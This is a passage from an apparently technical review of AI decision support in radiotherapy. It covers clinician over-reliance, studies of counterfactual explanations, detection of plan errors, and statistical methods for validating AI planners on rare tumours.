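Niraula and colleagues conclude that clinicians changed lung doses mainly to improve tumour control and liver doses mainly to reduce complications. In the lung group, 31 of the 41 changes raised the probabilities of both tumour control and complications. In the liver group, 25 of the 34 changes lowered both. The lung count comes from the paper's text. A figure caption gives 32, with ten changes in the other direction, but those add up to 42, so 31 is the count consistent with the total.

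Since the model makes both probabilities rise with dose, these counts show only that clinicians mostly raised lung doses and lowered liver doses. The AI recommended more than the usual 2 Gy for all eight lung patients and less than the usual 10 Gy for eight of the nine liver patients. Clinicians who started near the usual dose and moved part of the way towards the AI's recommendation would have produced the same pattern, which is a simpler explanation than a difference in clinical aims.

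The researchers judged whether the changes were improvements by scoring each dose with the same formula and the AI's own outcome model. This scoring is circular, as noted earlier, and should favour clinicians who act on the model's predictions. Even so, the average lung score rose by only 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one extra patient in 900 with a controlled tumour and no complication. More than half of the changed lung decisions scored slightly worse than before. The average liver score rose by 0.0059, or about one extra patient in 170. Niraula and colleagues interpret the results as an overall improvement, but gains this small, measured with the tool's own model, are not evidence that patients would benefit.

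The patients also came from the data used to train the AI. Niraula and colleagues point out that this gave the clinicians no unfair advantage, because they had never seen these patients and didn't know their outcomes, but accept that the predictions were probably better than they would be for new patients. A clinician who learned to trust the display on these cases might trust it too much at another hospital.

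The paper also states that transparency and explainability help to balance reliance on AI. The study could not test this because every clinician saw the recommendation and the displays together. If another group had seen only the green diamond with the recommended dose, the researchers could have checked whether the outcome plot made clinicians more selective or merely changed their minds more often, both of which appear in the remarks.

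### Whether reviewers notice errors in automated plans

Niraula and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, but their study could not easily have detected it, because no correct dose was known and the researchers didn't include any recommendations that they knew to be wrong. In other fields, wrong AI suggestions have misled even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

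In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had five physicists at one hospital review 20 automated prostate plans, five of which contained deliberate errors. (PTV, or planning target volume, is another name for the target.) They used a prototype of the next version of the planning software tested in ARCHERY, in which a person first has to type in the prescription and the margins. Two of the five plans with errors had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy. Four, including one of those two, had a margin of 3 mm on every side instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

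The paper reports that physicists detected 80% of the wrong prescriptions, although its list of cases and its counts of physicists suggest about 70%. Nobody questioned a correct prescription. The physicists did much worse on margins. Two never mentioned them and so missed all four errors. The other three caught every error but also raised false alarms on 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Together, these three made 31 false alarms and 12 correct detections. At that rate, people in a busy department would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

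Of the studies found, this experiment also comes closest to comparing plan review with and without extra information. For the second ten plans, the researchers added a label to each target's name to show whether its margin was standard. Two of the three physicists who checked margins raised fewer false alarms on these plans, but the patients were different and the numbers were small, and Court and colleagues concluded that the labels hadn't helped. The reviewers seemed to pay little attention to the labels, perhaps because they didn't expect such information in a name. The researchers then returned to the first ten plans and added a reference outline drawn 5 mm around the tissue to be treated, but this didn't reduce false alarms either. One physicist who had ignored margins started checking them, but only after hearing that they were the problem.

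Most dashboards and counterfactual explanations would also fail to show these errors. The software covered the undersized target well, so the dose-volume histogram (DVH) looked fine, as it does when an organ's contour is wrong. When measured on the correct prostate target, the median dose received by at least 98% of the volume fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. A counterfactual that traded bladder dose against target coverage would have been precise but based on the same wrong target.

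Court and colleagues tested physicists, who were told to assume that a doctor had already approved each plan, so the results don't show how oncologists would have performed. The mistakes were also made by people, not the AI, and the software carried them through. But the same weakness could affect faults in AI contours, since those also enter the plan before anyone sees a dose. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) highlight automation bias in contouring in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*.

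The physicists and researchers thought default margins set by each hospital would help most, followed by an alert whenever someone changes them. The developers are adding both to the software. Neither has been tested yet, but both act while the person is entering the margin and can still correct it in seconds.

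## What studies of counterfactual explanations found in other decisions

The closest evidence on how counterfactual explanations affect decisions comes from outside radiotherapy. Researchers have tested these explanations, or similar ones, with stroke therapists, cancer prescribers, hospital nurses and doctors, and online workers estimating house prices. Only some of these experiments recorded what people did when the AI was wrong, and their results were mixed.

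### Stroke therapists and wrong AI scores

In the most direct clinical test, Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), seven therapists with an average of about 13 years' experience and ten students with none assessed stroke patients' movements. They watched videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, then scored how fully each patient reached the target position and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, for example by leaning to one side. They gave a first score, saw the AI's score with an explanation, and then gave a final score.

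In one condition, participants saw a feature attribution, a chart of the three movement measurements that had influenced the AI most. In the other, they saw the same chart and a few lines of counterfactual text. According to one line, the AI's score would drop from a full to a limited range of motion if two joint measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19. Each participant made eight assessments in each condition, and Lee and Chew chose the videos so that the AI was right about three and wrong about five.

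The paper reports that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with feature attribution alone. The 21% is an absolute difference, 29 out of all 136 decisions. It is the net gain in correct decisions after subtracting the right outputs that participants wrongly rejected, so it doesn't measure over-reliance. The table shows acceptance of wrong outputs and rejection of right ones separately, using the paper's counts and the number of right and wrong outputs each group saw.

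| With counterfactuals added | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer, of 35 | 6 more, of 21 | 5 more, of 56 |
| Students | 28 fewer, of 50 | 4 more, of 30 | 24 more, of 80 |
| Everyone | 39 fewer, of 85 | 10 more, of 51 | 29 more, of 136 |

Therapists' over-reliance was 31 percentage points lower with counterfactuals, but their under-reliance was 29 points higher. The explanations seem to have made them more sceptical of the AI in general without doing much to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. The net effect was still positive because most of the outputs were wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, therapists who behaved the same way would catch about six more errors per 100 outputs and reject about 23 more correct outputs. That could still be worthwhile in plan review if accepting a flawed plan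 is five times as bad as a needless override, but the department would have to handle 29 more overrides per 100 plans.

Lee and Chew also report F1 scores, which combine two proportions. Precision is the share of a rater's positive answers that are right, recall is the share of true positives that the rater finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a therapist marks ten videos as showing compensation, is right about eight of them and misses four others. Precision is 80%, recall is 67% and the F1 score, which combines the two, is 73%. When the AI was wrong, therapists' F1 scores fell between their first and final answers by 8.6 points with feature attribution alone and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. Students' scores fell more, by 18.0 and 14.0 points respectively.

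These differences rest on very few answers. The therapists gave 35 answers to wrong outputs in each condition, so each answer changes simple accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Losing 2.8 points instead of 8.6 means the AI misled the therapists about once instead of three times. Their gain of five correct decisions was also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The F1 scores and the counts are hard to reconcile. The therapists' F1 losses differed between conditions by the equivalent of about two answers, yet they accepted 11 fewer wrong outputs with counterfactual explanations. The students' losses also differed by about two answers, but they accepted 28 fewer wrong outputs. The difference between F1 and accuracy is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The counts compare only final answers, so participants in the counterfactual condition may have given better first answers,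 before they saw any explanation. If so, the F1 losses are a better measure of the explanations' effect, and that effect was small.

Participants gave the AI an average trust score of about 74 out of 100 with feature attribution alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Since the AI was right only 37.5% of the time, Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals may help people judge an AI's accuracy. But a confusing display would also lower trust. Participants rated the counterfactual version as less useful, more frustrating and harder work, and one therapist said the text "could be more confusing". Repeating the experiment with an AI that is usually right would show whether better judgement or confusion lowered the trust scores, because only better judgement would then raise them.

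A follow-up shows how unstable results from such small samples are. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, let 16 therapists browse similar past patients, with the AI's record on each, to learn its strengths before relying on it. When the AI was wrong, their F1 scores fell by 7 points instead of 11. But the share of correct decisions rose only from 88.9% to 89.6%, a difference of about one decision.

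### Prescribers who skipped or misread explanations

Counterfactual text can help only if clinicians read it. In *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021), 16 participants thought aloud while making decisions with an AI tool. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants were physicians and pharmacists making prescribing decisions in oncology, and that they saw five types of explanation.

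| Type | What it tells the prescriber |
|---|---|
| Local | Why the AI made this recommendation |
| Global | How the model works in general |
| Counterfactual | At what point the recommendation would change |
| Example-based | Which similar patients are in the data |
| Confidence | How likely the recommendation is to be right |

The prescribers liked having explanations but often skipped them, because reading them delayed the decision or because they seemed redundant, complicated or irrelevant. Some misunderstood the explanations or looked to them to confirm what they already thought. Eight participants then helped design remedies, such as making clinicians confirm a decision before it takes effect and presenting a recommendation that challenges their assumptions.

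In a later, larger study, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) gave clinical scenarios to 41 practitioners who often used decision-support software. According to a summary by King's College London, the researchers compared four of the five explanation types (all but confidence) with no explanation, and some of the AI's recommendations were incorrect. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that participants found counterfactual and example-based explanations the easiest to understand. But participants accepted recommendations more readily when they came with an explanation, and the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones.

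This doesn't necessarily contradict the stroke experiment. Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with feature attribution and had no condition that showed participants only the AI's score. Counterfactuals could cause less over-reliance than feature attribution but more than no explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe the increase in acceptance for explanations in general, so it may have been smaller for counterfactuals. The recommendation-only arm of the reader study outlined earlier would make it possible to measure the difference in over-reliance between counterfactuals and no explanation.

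### Which explanations clinicians prefer

In a 2026 preprint, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems to compare counterfactual explanations with two alternatives. The explanations were for a model that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants reviewed five synthetic patients, all of whom the model rated as high-risk, and saw the three explanations of each rating in random order.

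The attribution explanation scored the measurements that raised the risk most. The counterfactual replaced some of the patient's measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen supply, with those of another patient until the risk fell below the alarm threshold. The rule-based explanation listed conditions, such as a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92, that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group almost regardless of the other measurements.

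Before seeing any explanation, participants listed the five measurements they considered most important. After each explanation they could revise the list, and they rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
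| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes made to the list of five | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution ranked first on every measure. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, its leads were statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a point on the rating scales. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant, although participants still considered attribution the most influential.

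The way the study measured influence also favoured attribution. Participants ranked the most important measurements, and an attribution explanation is itself a ranking of measurements. The attribution explanation showed five to seven measurements, including any shown in the other two explanations, whereas the counterfactual showed only the three to five it changed. A task asking what would have to improve before the patient was out of danger might have favoured the counterfactual.

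The study didn't measure decisions on wrong outputs. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, and participants made no treatment decisions, so an increase in trust could only look like a benefit. Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main form of explanation for clinical AI, with other types as a supplement, but they caution that explanations can make decisions worse when the prediction is wrong. In the stroke experiment, participants trusted the attribution display more and found it more useful, yet accepted more wrong outputs with it. A buyer choosing between planning tools should give little weight to a survey showing that clinicians liked one explanation better.

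The survey is more useful as a guide to layout. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. About three quarters preferred an attribution that listed only the most important features.

### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactual tools give one altered value for each input, such as a mean gland dose of 28.3 Gy. Newer methods give a range of values that would all produce the desired output. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested both kinds on 236 online workers who estimated house prices with an AI's help. They cite a finding by Delaney and colleagues that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods test them on users.

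Each participant belonged to one of four groups, which received no explanation, a feature attribution, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the AI's price by 50,000. In the first 20 trials, participants saw ten facts about a house, the AI's price and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. In the next 20, they guessed both the AI's price and the true price. In the last 30, they chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a £50 prize draw.

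Compared with the group given no explanation, only the interval group estimated prices significantly more accurately in the first trials and chose the AI significantly more often in the last trials. Intervals may not be better than points, though, because the point group showed a similar but weaker trend and the explanation groups didn't differ significantly from one another in the accuracy of their estimates. None of the explanations made participants better at predicting the AI's price.

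In half of the last 30 trials, the researchers hid three of the ten facts, and people knew that they lacked information. Every group chose the AI in most of those trials and at similar rates, whatever explanations they had seen earlier, so the intervals no longer had an effect.

Relying more on the AI probably helped participants on average in this task, because they tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates than when they followed the AI. But someone who always chose the AI's estimate without reading anything would also have benefited. To show appropriate reliance, the interval group would have had to choose the AI more often when its estimate was good and less often when it was bad. Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted.

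Ranges would suit goal counterfactuals in radiotherapy. A display might show that allowing the heart 2 to 3 Gy more would bring the lung V20 down to 22% or lower, which gives the oncologist some room for judgement. The developer would have to re-optimise at several points within the range, because a plan can miss a volume limit between two settings that both meet it. The screen should also make clear that the range describes a choice of goals, because an oncologist could easily mistake it for the uncertainty of the prediction, which may be much larger.

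### Objections shown only to trusting users

Lee and Chew hoped that counterfactuals would make people stop and think. A more direct way is to give people reasons why the AI may be wrong. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, such a counter-explanation is a case against the AI's output and need not reflect how the model works. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested counter-explanations on doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms and on laypeople answering school science questions.

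Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. Some of the laypeople instead used a version that overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time. In each case, participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust clearly affected the next case. When it was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

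The researchers then used a language model to write one or two reasons why each AI answer might be wrong. Some participants never saw these objections, some always did, and some saw them only after rating their trust above 8. Showing objections only at high trust reduced over-reliance at those times by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved the accuracy of final decisions. Showing them every time worked less well. Among laypeople using the overconfident AI, it led to worse results at high trust than showing none, perhaps because people stop reading objections that always appear.

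Forcing laypeople to pause for ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced over-reliance, so part of the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from the content of the objections. Like the two reliance ratios, these figures exclude cases where the participant's first answer matched the AI's, so they don't show whether an objection can correct a shared mistake.

A planning department couldn't easily copy this method because it depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and the user's earlier answers, but none of their methods reliably identified when trust was high or low. Asking oncologists for a trust score after every plan would be tedious, and they would have to give it without knowing whether their last decision was right. The method also raises an ethical problem, because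 oncologists should see any good reason the software finds to doubt a plan, even if they already distrust the AI. A department could more safely vary how prominently the screen displays the objection, or require a short pause before approval.

### What carries over to plan review

The experiments that measured decisions scored them against a correct answer, such as a movement score or a diagnosis. In the stroke experiment, the counterfactual helped users check the AI's answer against the video. A contour counterfactual similarly prompts the oncologist to check an outline against the scan, so the stroke results are most relevant to contour errors.

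A goal counterfactual instead offers another plan that may be just as acceptable. Nobody in these experiments had to choose between acceptable alternatives, so the results can't show whether seeing such alternatives leads to better choices.

Differences in expertise also limit the comparison. Students accounted for 24 of the 29 additional correct decisions in the stroke experiment, and the house-price study included no experts. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations on X-rays improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but had no statistically significant effect on that of radiologists. Oncologists who review plans in their own specialty resemble the radiologists, so they may gain less than these studies suggest. Trainees might gain more, and so might doctors working outside their specialty, as most of the clinicians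 who tested ARCliDS were. A reader study should report results for these groups separately from those for specialists.

The tasks were also much smaller than a plan review. Therapists took 49 seconds per assessment with feature attribution alone and 70 seconds with counterfactuals, even though the explanation covered only three measurements. If a seven-minute plan review lengthened in the same proportion, it would take ten minutes. A plan counterfactual can alter the dose to a dozen structures, and a display that lists them all encourages the skipping that Naiseh and colleagues observed. The first line of the display should probably show the largest improvement and the largest loss, with the full table one click away.

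The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study learned the right answer within seconds, as did the house-price workers for their first 40 houses, so they could adjust their trust as the AI succeeded or failed. Oncologists get no such quick feedback on a plan. Without a way to learn when to trust the AI, they may mostly keep their first answers, as the dermatologists did. The second reviews of accepted plans suggested earlier could provide some feedback if the department showed the results to the oncologists who had approved those plans.

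## Validating the tools for rare tumours

Oncologists can learn when to trust an AI planner only if they see enough of its plans and find out which ones were flawed. For a rare tumour, an oncologist may approve three plans a year, and the developer may have had only 20 patients to test the software on. A planner that fails in one patient out of seven could produce 20 good plans in a row by luck.

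### What counts as rare

European cancer registries call a cancer rare if doctors diagnose fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. The threshold comes from RARECARE, an EU-funded project. *Rare cancers are not so rare* (2011), the project's analysis, estimated that rare cancers together account for 541,000 new cases a year in Europe, or 22% of diagnoses. Cancer Care Ontario uses the same threshold. For comparison, it gives the rates of the four most common cancers, from 57 per 100,000 for colorectal cancer to 145 for breast cancer.

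For other rare diseases, the EU counts the people living with the disease at a given time. The *definition of rare cancers* from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) notes that this number depends on mortality. A fairly common cancer that kills quickly could therefore look rare, which is why RARECARE counted new diagnoses.

Several rare tumours are particularly important in radiotherapy. Sarcomas, cancers of bone and soft tissue, can grow almost anywhere in the body and have many subtypes. Chordomas grow along the spine and at the base of the skull, often against the spinal cord or brainstem. Childhood brain tumours lie in tissue that is still developing, so an unnecessary gray of radiation can do more harm than it would in an adult.

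In a region of one million people, a tumour just under the rarity threshold is diagnosed in at most 60 new patients a year. If a tumour is ten times rarer and half of the patients receive radiotherapy, the region's hospital plans three treatments a year and needs almost seven years to collect 20 plans. By then it has probably replaced its scanner or its planning software. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, cite a survey in which half of European children's cancer centres each irradiated fewer than 25 children a year.

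A patient with a common tumour can also be a rare case for the software, for example because they have a transplanted kidney or are being treated with a new technique. The methods below apply to these patients too.

### The planner, the explanation and the clinician

A department has to validate the planner, the explanation and the clinician's use of them, and each step takes more patients than the one before.

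If a planner produces a flawed plan with probability p, the chance of seeing no flawed plan in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Patients tested, none with a flawed plan | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

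If one of 20 patients has a flawed plan, the true rate of flawed plans could be as high as 22%. With one flawed plan, a department needs 93 patients to rule out a rate above 5%, instead of the 59 it needs with none.

An explanation takes more patients to validate because it doesn't apply to all of them. Suppose the most useful counterfactual for chordoma concerns the trade-off between target coverage and brainstem dose, and only one patient in three has a target close enough to the brainstem for that to matter. Showing that this explanation is wrong in at most 5% of cases takes 59 such patients, or about 177 chordoma patients in total. A tester can ask several questions about each patient, but the answers share one scan, one set of contours and one beam arrangement, so five answers about one patient give less evidence than one answer about each of five patients.

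Clinicians' use of the tool is the hardest part to validate because only flawed plans can reveal over-reliance. The reader study sketched earlier needed 46 flawed plans, even with eight oncologists per arm reading each one. If a planner produces a flawed plan for one patient in five, a series of 20 patients yields only four. The study needs the equivalent of 152 independent readings, and adding oncologists can't make up the difference. If two readings of the same plan have a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier, four plans can provide the equivalent of at most 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 independent readings.

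Flawed plans are harder to collect when the planner is better. With a failure rate of 5%, a hospital would have to plan 920 patients to collect 46 naturally flawed plans. A reliance study using natural errors is therefore impossible for most rare tumours, and the department has to combine a little direct evidence with evidence from elsewhere.

### How scarce data distort the display

A shortage of past cases also makes the tools worse, often without any visible sign. For example, a reference band might run from the lowest to the highest dose among n past patients. If a new patient is of the same kind, all n + 1 patients are equally likely to have the highest dose, and equally likely to have the lowest. An ordinary plan therefore falls outside the band, raising a false alarm, with probability 2 ÷ (n + 1). This is 10% with 19 past patients but 33% with five.

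The software can find more patients by loosening its definition of "similar". For a chordoma at the base of the skull, it might add patients with throat cancer. The band would look smoother and more authoritative, but it would reflect patients whose tumours lay further from the brainstem, so a good chordoma plan would appear to give the brainstem far too much dose.

Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness. The standard formula measures how far the alternative is from the patient's own plan, but not how far it is from any patient the model has learned from. A small change usually produces a plan that resembles some real ones when the archive is large, but in an archive of 20 it may produce a plan unlike any of them, and the output then depends more on the form of the model's equations than on data. The brain tumour MRI model discussed earlier had this problem when its developers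 asked it about a dose that no patient had received.

The formula's scaling is also unstable. Suppose five past patients had mean parotid doses of 26, 27, 28, 29 and 40 Gy. The median is 28 Gy and the median absolute deviation is 1 Gy. If the patient with 27 Gy had received 20 Gy instead, the deviation would be 2 Gy and the software would count every change in parotid dose as half as large, so one patient's dose could change which alternative the oncologist sees.

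Outcome models are affected most because they learn from failures and complications, which may be few even in a large series. Niraula and colleagues report that 95 of the 99 patients in the data behind the ARCliDS liver model had local control, meaning the treated tumour did not grow back. The 2023 paper on the software reports a single failure among the adaptively treated patients, so the two figures probably refer to different groups. In the 99-patient data, someone who predicted control for every patient would be right 96% of the time without using any information about dose.

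Four failures are too few to show how tumour control depends on dose. Suppose 50 of the patients had received a lower dose and 49 a higher one, with three failures in the lower-dose group and one in the higher. The failure rates would be 6% and 2%, which would look like a benefit from the higher dose. If one of the three failures had occurred in the higher-dose group instead, both rates would be about 4%. At the overall rate of 4 failures in 99 patients, a developer would need about 1,240 patients to collect 50 failures.

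The model had so few failures to learn from that it produced the nearly flat control curve described earlier. After seeing the curve for one patient, a clinician said that "it seems like omitting last two fractions should be an option" (a fraction is one treatment session). This was a sensible reading of the display, but the curve was not based on any evidence about what happens to patients who skip those sessions.

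Niraula and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by giving the rare outcomes more weight in training and creating artificial examples of them, but they report that such techniques fall short when the data are this unbalanced. The complication data were also misleading. The patients whose livers received the highest doses had no complications, while some patients with poor liver function were at risk from lower doses. The software's original goal for liver patients was a tumour control probability (TCP) above 90% with a normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) below 25%. It couldn't meet this goal across the patient population, so the developers relaxed both limits to 50%.

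### Pooling patients across hospitals

The most direct remedy is to include patients from more hospitals. Twenty hospitals that each treat three patients a year would collect 300 in five years, enough to set an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate if none of their plans is flawed. Privacy law often prevents hospitals from pooling their scans. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and returns the result for another round of training.

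Ding and colleagues did this for children with kidney tumours or neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, at hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg. They used 310 CT scans from 272 children to train and test software that outlines organs in the upper abdomen. Utrecht had 160 children for training and Heidelberg only 35. Hospital firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the researchers exchanged the weights through cloud storage, which added less than 3% to the training time.

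Each hospital's own model did significantly worse on the other hospital's patients for four to seven of the nine organs tested. The federated model did about as well as the local model at both hospitals. Its average gain, between 0.003 and 0.007 on the Dice score, was too small for an oncologist to notice on the screen. The Dice score is twice the volume two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 means perfect overlap.

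The benefit was larger in children with unusual anatomy. Surgeons had removed one kidney from 16 of the test patients. The Heidelberg model drew the removed kidney in ten cases, the Utrecht model in three and the federated model in two. But the federated model missed a left kidney that was present on three scans from two children. In one child the kidney lay unusually low, near the hip, and all three models mistook it for bowel. In the other it was very small.

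These failures matter more for plan review than the average score does. A kidney without an outline has no dose-volume histogram (DVH) curve and no line in the list of limits, so the dashboard would show no problem even if the plan irradiated the organ. Pooling two hospitals' data didn't help with a kidney near the hip, presumably because neither hospital had enough such cases. Ding and colleagues didn't test the model at a third hospital, and they filled in some missing outlines with software partly trained on Utrecht patients, so the two datasets were not fully independent.

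Pooling treatment plans is harder than pooling organ outlines because a kidney is defined in much the same way in both cities, but hospitals make different compromises between treating the target and sparing the organs. A pooled failure rate can also hide one hospital where the software performs badly, so the partners should publish each site's results as well as the total.

### Learning from common tumours

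In transfer learning, a developer trains a model on a common tumour and then continues training it on the few patients available for a rare one. By then the model has learned, for instance, how dose falls off outside a target, so it has to learn only how the rare tumour differs.

In *Enhanced dose prediction for head and neck cancer artificial intelligence‐driven radiotherapy*, Wang, Maniscalco and colleagues (2025) tested this with a new technique for a common cancer. Conventional treatment irradiates the whole region of the neck where cancer may have spread. The new technique treats only suspicious lymph nodes, with a 5 mm margin. A second version adapts the plan every day and cuts the margin to about 1 mm. The researchers tuned a model trained on 80 conventional plans, using 35 plans for the first version and seven for the second. The errors below are for the mean target dose, converted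 from percentages into grays using the 70 Gy prescription.

| Model | New technique, 35 training plans | Daily adaptive version, 7 training plans |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, not tuned | 2.29% (1.6 Gy) | 2.38% (1.7 Gy) |
| Trained from scratch on the new plans | 1.10% (0.8 Gy) | 2.86% (2.0 Gy) |
| Conventional model, tuned on the new plans | 0.71% (0.5 Gy) | 0.86% (0.6 Gy) |

With seven plans, training from scratch gave a worse model than not training on the new technique at all, while tuning cut the error by almost two thirds. The benefit was less clear for organs at risk. Tuning with 35 plans lowered the error in mean dose for six of the seven organs compared, but none of these improvements was statistically significant, and each test used only ten plans. These results therefore give reviewers little reassurance about organ doses.

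The study also shows that the source has to match closely. When Wang and colleagues applied the model tuned for 5 mm margins to the daily adaptive plans, its target error was 2.26%, nearly as high as the untuned model's. These two techniques treat the same region of the body and differ mainly in their margins, whereas a chordoma differs from a throat cancer in many more ways.

Even hospitals treating the same tumour may need separately tuned models. In *Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy*, Kandalan, Nguyen and Rezaeian (2020) adapted a prostate model to three planning styles within one hospital, using 14 to 29 cases for each, and to another hospital's style, using 20. The average overlap between the adapted models' predicted dose regions and the actual ones was 0.88 to 0.95 for the internal styles and 0.92 to 0.96 for the external one. Twenty patients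 can be enough to adapt a model to a new planning style if it was already trained on the same anatomy.

Less is known about transferring outcome models. *Current status and future directions of multimodal deep learning*, a review of NTCP models for head and neck cancer, describes transfer learning as less established for dose data than for diagnostic images.

Developers can also borrow evidence when they validate a planner. In Bayesian borrowing, results from a common tumour count towards the estimate for the rare one, but with a reduced weight w. In simplified form,

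estimated failure rate = (failures in rare + w × failures in common) ÷ (patients in rare + w × patients in common).

Suppose a planner produced flawed plans for two of 20 sarcoma patients and six of 300 patients with a common tumour in the same part of the body.

| Weight on the common tumour | Estimated failure rate for sarcoma |
|---|---|
| 0 (no borrowing) | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% |
| 1 (full borrowing) | 2.5% |

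The sarcoma patients did not change between the rows, so the improvement from 10% to 2.5% comes entirely from the assumption that the two tumours are alike. The department should choose the weight before it sees the results, lower it if the two groups disagree, and always report the estimates with and without borrowing side by side. It can also borrow for one part of the planner and not another. Outlines of the spinal cord should probably get a high weight, because the cord looks much the same whatever tumour the patient has, while outlines of the target should get almost none.

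### Planted errors and simulated patients

Researchers can get more flawed plans from a small series by planting one error in a copy of each sound plan. With 20 sound plans, this gives them 20 flawed plans instead of the four that occurred naturally. Each oncologist should see only one version of each patient's plan. By the same calculation as before, 20 flawed plans amount to at most 100 independent readings, which is still too few to detect a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 25%. With very many readers, the study could detect a fall to about 22%. A centre with a rare-tumour series should therefore combine its plans with those of other centres or accept that it can detect only large effects.

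Simulated anatomy lets developers test conditions missing from their archive. All of Utrecht's children had lain on their backs for the scan, while some in Heidelberg had lain on their left side. Ding and colleagues digitally rotated the test scans to imitate children lying on their back, front or either side. The Utrecht model's Dice score fell by more than 0.3 when the simulated patient lay on the right side or face down. The federated model had been trained on scans rotated in all four directions, and its score varied by no more than 0.016. A test like this needs very few resources and can reveal a serious weakness before any patient is at risk.

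A rotated scan still contains the same organs and tumour, so it can't show how the software handles a kidney near the hip. Because researchers choose which simulated cases to include, the share that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in the clinic.

Simulation can't supply missing outcomes either. To train the part of ARCliDS that recommends doses, Niraula and colleagues used a network that imitates real records to generate 10,000 artificial patients for each disease. The software could then practise on many combinations of features, but the model built on the real patients, 71 of them for liver cancer, still supplied the outcome of each dose. The researchers considered generating outcomes as well, but judged it impossible with so few patients and failures. The artificial records also matched the real ones better for some features than for others. The change in one blood protein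 scored 0.75 on a scale from 0, where the real and artificial values fully overlap, to 1, where they don't overlap at all.

### Prediction intervals from a few patients

Split conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a stated chance of containing the true value. The developer sets aside n calibration patients whom the model has not trained on, measures how far each prediction missed and sorts the errors. For a coverage of 90%, the interval extends on either side of the new prediction by the k-th smallest error, where

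k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.

With nine patients k is 9, so the largest of the nine errors sets the interval. If the errors in mean brainstem dose were 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.8 Gy, a prediction of 28 Gy would have an interval from 24.2 to 31.8 Gy. As with the reference band, if the new patient resembles the nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error, so there is a 90% chance that the new patient's error does not exceed the largest of the nine. With eight patients k is still 9, but there are only eight errors. The minimum is therefore nine patients for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

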